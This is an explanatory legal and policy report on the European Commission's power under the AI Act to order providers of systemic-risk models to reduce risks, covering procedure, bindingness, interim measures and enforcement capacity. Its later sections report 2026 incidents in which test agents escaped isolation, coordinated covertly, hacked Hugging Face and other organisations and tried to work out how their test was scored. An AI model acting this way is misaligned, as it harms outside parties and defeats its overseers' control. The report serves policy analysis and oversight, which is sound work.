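# Orders to reduce systemic risks from AI models: how regulators justify them and how developers can contest them

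## What is a mitigation order, and who can make one?

In this report, a "mitigation order" is a request by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that the developer of an AI model "implement mitigation measures" because the model may endanger society at large, not only its individual users. The Commission can make such a request under Article 93(1)(b) of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on AI. The Commission's online text of *Article 93* allows this only where the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The article doesn't list particular measures. The Act never uses the word "order" for these requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

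By early December 2026, four months after the power took effect, the Commission had announced no mitigation order. It had sent developers written questions, with no visible formal enforcement beyond that.

### The models and the risks

A mitigation order goes to a model's "provider". The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the big chatbots, is one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

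Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines also use training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations) used to train the model. According to the Commission's general FAQ, the guidelines use a threshold of 10^23 operations to help identify a general-purpose model, provided that it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

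Mitigation orders concern a much smaller class of models, those with systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties such a risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", that is, through the many products and companies that build on the model. A model that helps unskilled people attack computer networks would plausibly qualify, but a fault in one company's customer-service bot normally would not. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples: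 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

Which models count as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses, so the class would be difficult to police without a fixed threshold. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* sets one by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Exceeding the threshold determines which duties apply, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous, and a finding of "serious and substantiated concern" requires much more.

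Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises these as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-source release can exempt a provider from some of the Article 53 duties but not from those in Article 55.

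### The institutions

Only the Commission can make a mitigation order. Its AI Office does the daily work of supervising providers of general-purpose models, and under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. National authorities enforce the Act against most other AI systems but cannot issue mitigation orders. The AI Office is small for the job, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe.

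Two bodies advise it. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who can alert the AI Office about a model on their own initiative. It has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation and inform it of measures that follow an alert.

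Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which sets out ways to meet the Act's duties, or comply by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but the Article 55 duties still apply to its most capable models.

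### From monitoring to a fine

The Act lists the Commission's powers roughly in order of severity, but the Commission does not have to use each one before moving to the next. The only step it must take before making a mitigation order is the evaluation.

| Step | Article | Must it come before a mitigation order? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and complaints | 89 | No |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | 90 | No |
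| Request for information | 91 | Only if the evaluation tests compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Yes |
| Structured dialogue | 91, 92 and 93 | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | No; it is an alternative measure |
| Fine | 101 | No; it can punish a refusal afterwards |

Monitoring is an ongoing task for the AI Office, and much of its information will come from outsiders. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These companies see a model's faults early and often have a commercial reason to report them. Whistleblowers who work with providers can also use a secure channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

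The scientific panel's warning is called a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing the Board, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. It may also start without an alert.

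A request for information is the first formal tool. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The panel can also prompt a request if it shows why it needs the information.

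Information requests are limited because the provider writes the answers. An evaluation lets the Commission examine the model itself, through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code" (European Commission's online text of *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry it out. The AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check the provider's compliance, but only where the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, and for this ground the article does not require a prior request for information. The second ground is therefore the quicker route to an order in an urgent case. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the detailed procedure.

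Three articles allow the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, access to a model or a measure, but none requires it to. In a dialogue about a measure, the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and close the case without an order.

Article 93 contains three powers. Point (a) lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, the latter of which covers the EU representatives of foreign providers. It does not mention Article 55, so the Commission cannot use point (a) to request improvements if it thinks a provider tests its most capable model too little or guards it badly. It can do so under point (b), the mitigation order, but only after an evaluation. Point (c) covers restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. This is the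 heaviest intervention of the three, yet its text does not require an evaluation, only that the measure meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". The Act defines "withdrawal" of an AI system as preventing its further supply, and "recall" as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. These definitions are written for AI systems, so their meanings have to be carried over to models.

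Finally, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's online text of *Article 101*. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider first. It can impose a fine for refusing to carry out a measure under Article 93, breaching the Act, giving a bad answer to a request for information, or refusing to give access to a model. The Commission can therefore, in principle, fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without ever having made a mitigation order. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider has made.

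### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. These began before the formal powers applied, so they are not the structured dialogue of Articles 91 to 93. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they remain "a first tool of choice", and the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

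The AI Office did not hold back for long and sent its first requests for information in late August. An article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary, dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, he quotes the title of the request, and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may reflect publicity, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

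The Commission sent two sets of questions. One, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital, citing the news site Euractiv, the Commission asked how the developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and what would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what happens to their recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. According to the Mondaq article, these companies had not published detailed summaries of their training content or taken part in the informal talks. Some press reports merge the two sets, which makes it look as if the Commission questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities.

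The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said at the time that the requests did not cover every provider because the AI Office was already in close contact with some. In November she spoke of a request to all the main AI companies, so it remains unclear exactly which companies received requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both had accidents in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A German news agency report of 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), said that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after such attacks. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" them, which is a strong word because a request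 for information comes before any formal investigation. It is also unclear whether the Commission made a new request in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen's remarks from the Euronews report, and the topics she lists (security, external evaluation, monitoring of use) are those of the August questionnaire.

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon the following week. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since. Uuk (2026), citing a Commission spokesperson in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the questions also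 covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained the second round of questions in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Both companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a better questionnaire will be of limited use, and the Commission has a stronger case for examining the models directly.

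The AI Office has been preparing for that. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it sought expert input for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. But by early December there was no public sign that it had opened an Article 92 evaluation, started a structured dialogue about mitigation measures, or made any provider's commitments binding. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the answers to the August questions were still being analysed and that investigations were possible. An open letter from the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, summarised by Uuk, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

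## Why order safeguards instead of relying on fines, liability or voluntary promises?

The law can make a company careful by making it pay for the harm it causes or by telling it in advance what to do. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows its own product best. A mitigation order takes away part of that choice, so its supporters have to explain why the threat of paying later isn't enough.

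The main argument for orders is that a model can harm people who aren't the developer's customers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the damage. When the developer decides whether a safeguard is worth its price, it has a financial reason to count only the losses it will bear itself.

### When the threat of damages deters too little

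In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

The strongest grounds for regulating advanced AI are that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes and may never be successfully sued for it. Suppose a safeguard costs €100 million and lowers the chance of a €100 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents €1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a company with €20 billion in assets can't lose more than €20 billion. If victims have a one-in-four chance of winning damages, the safeguard saves the company €50 million (1% × 25% × €20 billion), half of what it costs. These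 figures are invented, and a real company would also fear losing customers and damaging its reputation. Still, the gap between the company's loss and society's loss grows with the size of the accident.

Some harm also can't be undone. Damages can't bring back people who have died, and nobody can reliably retrieve a stolen model once copies have spread. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, covers dangers as extreme as "existential threats". After such an event, there might be no court left to award damages or company left to pay them.

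Lawsuits are uncertain even for smaller accidents, because several parties stand between the developer and the victim. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Agence France-Presse that if a provider sells a model that then hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the EU shelved planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable. Reviving those rules would make lawsuits easier to win but would not address harm too large for any company to pay for.

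Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator also examines models that would never have hurt anyone. The AI Act limits the cost of regulation by reserving mitigation orders for a small class of models.

The remaining factor is knowledge, which counts against orders because developers know more than regulators about how they trained a model, what their tests found and what a safeguard would cost. Their advantage is smaller than in most industries, though, because they often don't know how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to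 find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

This uncertainty weakens the usual reason for leaving the decision to the developer. It also makes an order harder to justify, because the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern". It can't act on a guess even under the precautionary principle, the EU doctrine for acting under scientific uncertainty.

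*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that liability and regulation generally work better together than alone, because regulators lack information and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. For AI, this suggests leaving harm from a faulty customer-service bot to the courts and reserving orders for harm too large for any lawsuit to remedy.

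### Why a fine is not enough

Under the AI Act, a regulator can fine a developer before any accident happens, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A model may turn out to be dangerous even though its developer took reasonable care. To order safeguards, the regulator must have a concern about the model but doesn't have to find the developer at fault.

The maximum fine also depends on the company's turnover, not on the possible damage. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, whether the danger was a day of disrupted services or an epidemic. And a fine leaves the model unchanged. The company may fix the problem to avoid another fine, but the fine doesn't specify what needs fixing.

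Penalties also depend on evidence, much of which the developer controls. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, studied this problem with a mathematical model of a developer, a business customer and a regulator that can punish only when it has evidence. The developer chooses how open to be to audits and how much effort to put into reducing harm. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor the product. The developer ends up exactly as open as its customers require and no more, because extra openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. Up to the point where no harm remains, its effort to reduce harm is

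effort = (F / k) × (H + D)

Here F is the scale of the penalty and k reflects how quickly the cost of mitigation rises. H is the developer's exposure to enforcement through its own openness and the customer's monitoring, and D is its exposure through audits it doesn't control.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. It falls only to 37% when the customer can't easily switch to another product and there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and didn't test the example against real companies, so the zero deserves little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, and it supports the AI Act's sequence of evaluating a model before issuing an order, because an evaluation is an audit that the developer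 doesn't control.

The same model also supports liability, because the developer makes more effort when it has to pay according to the harm that results, even where the regulator is bad at finding evidence.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Orders would be unnecessary if developers restrained themselves. For a while, Anthropic was the best example of a company that had promised to do so. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out stronger safeguards for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

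Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general pledge to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, though this promise lapses once it no longer believes the lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors at its level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic itself judges whether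 either situation has arisen. A later update made clear that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The company's reason was that if one developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

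Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw Anthropic's change to the policy as a broken commitment, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. An advocate of the change replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The advocate also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the pledge was binding. This reply has some force as a defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it undermines the case for relying on such pledges, because a promise that a company may withdraw when its rivals race ahead gives the public no protection during a race, when they need it most.

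In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI reportedly took two precautions that no authority had ordered. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

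OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop training voluntarily, probably at considerable cost. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had reached outside systems, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The AI Office had also sent out its first questions a few weeks earlier, so it's hard to know what OpenAI would have done with no regulator watching. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House the same month is also voluntary. An order would add little when a company has already stopped for good reasons, but it is useful when a company doesn't stop or resumes too early.

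### Four objections

The Commission may choose the wrong safeguard because it knows less than the developer. An evaluation and a structured dialogue can narrow this gap but not close it. A developer that has spent months testing a filter will understand its side effects better than an official who has had access for a few weeks.

An order may also require a safeguard that soon becomes outdated. Earlier versions of Anthropic's own safety policy, for example, listed specific controls for each safety level, and the company now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to demonstrate, such as that people with basic technical training won't get significant help in making biological weapons. The Commission could likewise require a result and leave the method to the developer.

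Anthropic concedes that people may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation, so a provider facing a fine for missing a loosely worded target could fairly complain that it never knew what the Commission wanted. A precise order is easier to enforce but goes out of date sooner. The best compromise is probably to require a measurable result and set a date on which the Commission must review that requirement.

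Safeguards can also block useful work. People who defend computer networks look for the same flaws as people who attack them, so a model that refuses to find flaws is less useful to both. Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted users wider access, as Anthropic's existing protections do, but vetting takes time, and governments can get it wrong. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, so the restriction delayed a public authority's safety check.

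The hardest objection to answer is that an order binds only one provider. If a rival offers an equally dangerous model without the safeguard, customers may switch to it and the risk will remain. The AI Act covers foreign companies that place their models on the EU market, so an order needn't favour American or Chinese developers over European ones. The Commission could also examine all comparable models at once. But it can't control what a company does in other markets, and a provider might withhold its model from Europe to avoid an expensive change.

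Anthropic instead sees competition as a reason for wider regulation. Its policy says third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers, and countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. This is a fair argument, but until other governments act, European orders will be least effective against the risks that cross borders most easily.

### Is the Commission up to it?

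All of this assumes that the regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and the AI Office has few people to do it. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safety unit, which evaluates models, had 36 staff. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. If all of them had joined the safety unit, it would have roughly doubled in size. But the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The reports were probably describing the same small team.

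Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). This expertise is better suited to the hacking incidents of 2026 than to the danger of biological weapons, for which the Office would probably need outside experts.

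Money is part of the difficulty. The Office had €46.5 million in 2025, while Britain's AI safety institute began with £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also found that at least two people had left the Office for the institute that year. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech website AI Founders. The article predicts that enforcement will remain selective and depend on complaints until the team grows.

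Even with more staff, the Office wouldn't be independent, because it is part of the Commission, a political body that also negotiates with Washington over trade. President Trump opposes regulating AI, and European fines on American technology companies have already irritated him. An unnamed EU official told Agence France-Presse that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the Office "political backing, operational independence, resources, and technical staff".

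Despite the one anonymous remark, the Commission's record in other fields suggests that it may not give way. McNeil writes that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before AI enforcement began. American pressure may also ease. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. But a fine for past conduct is easier to defend politically than an order to change a product that European companies and governments rely on every day.

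The EU faces pressure both to reduce regulation and to enforce its AI rules more strictly. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists asked EU leaders for more money for AI and "binding cuts to red tape", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Voss, by contrast, complains that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The Commission's spokesman calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says that providers have already had to hand over information under them, though he wouldn't give details.

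The signatories of that month's open letter to the European Council, who also want fuller enforcement, object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they want the EU to be able to check those claims independently, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests. Independent checks are the more urgent demand for mitigation orders, because the Commission already has the legal power to issue an order but, without its own evidence, would have to base it on claims made by the company it wants to restrain.

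## Is a "request" binding, and which models does it reach?

A mitigation order is binding even though the AI Act calls it a "request", because a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It is harder to say which models the power covers. The Commission can send a request only to the provider of a general-purpose model that counts as being on the EU market, but some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models.

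### What each part of Article 93(1) allows

Article 93(1) contains three powers. Point (a) covers compliance with Articles 53 and 54, point (b) covers mitigation orders, and point (c) covers restriction, withdrawal and recall. According to the European Commission's online text, all three apply only "where necessary and appropriate".

Point (a) mostly concerns documents. The Commission could use it to demand a missing copyright policy, but not to enforce the extra duties in Article 55. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act requires. Because incident reporting falls under Article 55, the Commission can't use point (a) to request that report. It could ask for the facts under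 Article 91 or try to fine OpenAI for the breach. But the power to fine took effect only in August, so OpenAI could object that a fine would be retroactive punishment.

The omission of Article 55 looks deliberate, because an earlier draft also referred only to the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. This may be because Article 55 tells providers to assess and mitigate risks without specifying how, so a request simply to comply with it would add little. A mitigation order, by contrast, follows an evaluation, which should give the Commission something specific to ask for.

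Point (b) requires a concern about risk but no infringement. A provider that has fully followed the Code of Practice can still receive a mitigation order if the evaluation reveals a serious danger that nobody foresaw. A breach alone isn't enough, since a provider may file a report late without its model endangering anyone. Any dispute is therefore likely to be more about how dangerous the model is than about the provider's conduct.

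Point (c) requires neither an evaluation nor an infringement, and it covers any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market with less evidence than it needs to have a filter added. A court would probably not accept that, because the Commission must still show that the measure is necessary, which would be hard without strong evidence about the model. The wording makes more sense for emergencies, when an evaluation would take too long.

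Even withdrawing a model may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He thinks it is more important to ask which powers could prevent the next incident.

### How binding is a request?

Some textual arguments support treating a request as optional. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make a provider's commitments "binding" by "decision", but neither word appears in Article 93(1). According to the European Commission's summary of Article 91, a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 93 lists no such requirements for requested measures.

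The arguments that a request is binding are stronger. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and such a fine makes sense only if the provider had a duty to comply. The Act also uses "request" for access to a model under Article 92, and the European Commission's summary of that article, which isn't legally binding, states that providers "must comply with these requests or face fines". The detailed procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) refer to a "decision requesting access", so a request can take the form of a formal decision.

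The drafting history doesn't settle whether a request is binding. An earlier version of point (b) included the words "require a provider to implement mitigation measures" after "may request providers to". Lawmakers may have changed this to choose a softer term, or only to correct the grammar.

In EU competition cases, the Commission can send a simple request for information, which the company may leave unanswered, or demand the information by decision and fine the company if it refuses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request without first demanding the information by decision.

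A requested measure is therefore best understood as a legal obligation. But to punish a refusal, the Commission would have to show that the provider knew what it had to do and by when, and a suggestion in a structured dialogue wouldn't be enough. The Commission would be wise to adopt a formal decision that names the measure and sets a deadline. That would also make it clearer whether the provider can challenge the request in court.

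The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Openly refusing to comply with a clear decision would normally satisfy the requirement of intent or negligence. The Commission has five years from the end of the refusal to impose the fine. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, steps such as a new request for information restart this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

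The Implementing Regulation also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which charge a company for each day it disobeys. But Article 101 only allows the Commission to impose fines, and an implementing act can't add a new penalty. A wealthy provider might therefore pay a single fine and keep refusing, though the Commission could presumably fine it again.

Refusal could have other consequences. The Commission could next request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model, though this request would also be backed by a fine, because the Act gives officials no means of switching off a model themselves. It could also reopen a fining case that it had closed, if the requested measures proved ineffective. And it could treat the refusal as evidence that the provider had breached its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55, which is a separate ground for a fine.

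In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, based on how enforcement of EU data-protection and cybersecurity law began. He argues that having to stop using a system until it can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a one-time penalty.

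### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation appears to give the Commission a stronger power than a request. Before it opens a fining case, the Commission may "order interim measures" by decision, including a ban on making a model available. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight.

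| Measure | What the Commission must show, beyond necessity | Does Article 101 list a fine for refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance request, Article 93(1)(a) | A need for action to comply with Articles 53 or 54 | Yes |
| Mitigation order, Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation and serious, substantiated concern of systemic risk | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | Nothing specific | Yes |
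| Interim measure, Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation | Urgency, risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | No |

Interim measures can come faster than a mitigation order because they don't require an evaluation. But they depend on an apparent breach, so they can't help when a provider has complied with its obligations and its model is still dangerous. Enforcement also has an odd gap, because Article 101 lists breaches of the AI Act and refusals of measures under Article 93 as grounds for fines, but not disobedience to an interim measure under the Implementing Regulation. The Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

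It is doubtful whether the Commission could create this power. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows EU legislation to authorise the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. The Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the EU's network of employment services, that such acts may add detail to the law but may not amend or supplement it, even on minor points.

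The Implementing Regulation relies on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which concerns arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which concerns arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for fining cases. A sales ban is neither an arrangement for an evaluation nor a safeguard for the provider. It is also hard to call the ban part of a fining case, because the Commission would impose it before opening one. The committee that reviews the Commission's implementing acts under the AI Act approved the Regulation, but its approval can't extend what the AI Act authorises.

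The Commission has two possible defences. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice allowed it to order interim measures in competition cases, even though the competition regulation of the time didn't mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late. The Commission could also argue that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict a model and that the Implementing Regulation merely sets conditions for doing so urgently. The second argument is stronger, but it would cover only market restrictions, and Article 5(3) isn't limited to those. Article 5(3) would probably fail as an independent source of power. The Commission can avoid the problem by basing an emergency restriction directly on Article 93(1)(c).

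### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Help Net Security writes that the agents were looking for test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

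Anthropic also disclosed its three breaches the same month, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office later judged these insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Euronews article.

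An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, centered on when a company markets a product or puts it into use. The Italian news site Punto Informatico writes that the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first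 legal clashes with the companies.

The Act's text favours Scannell. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The attack affected the market, but OpenAI didn't supply anything to Hugging Face.

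Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test fell under this exception once the agents reached real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory to collect data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission's strongest argument may be about timing. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This seems to conflict with the official's promise not to enforce during testing. Both statements can hold if the duties also cover training once the company has put the model on the market. The Commission could then examine what the provider did, or failed to do, before release.

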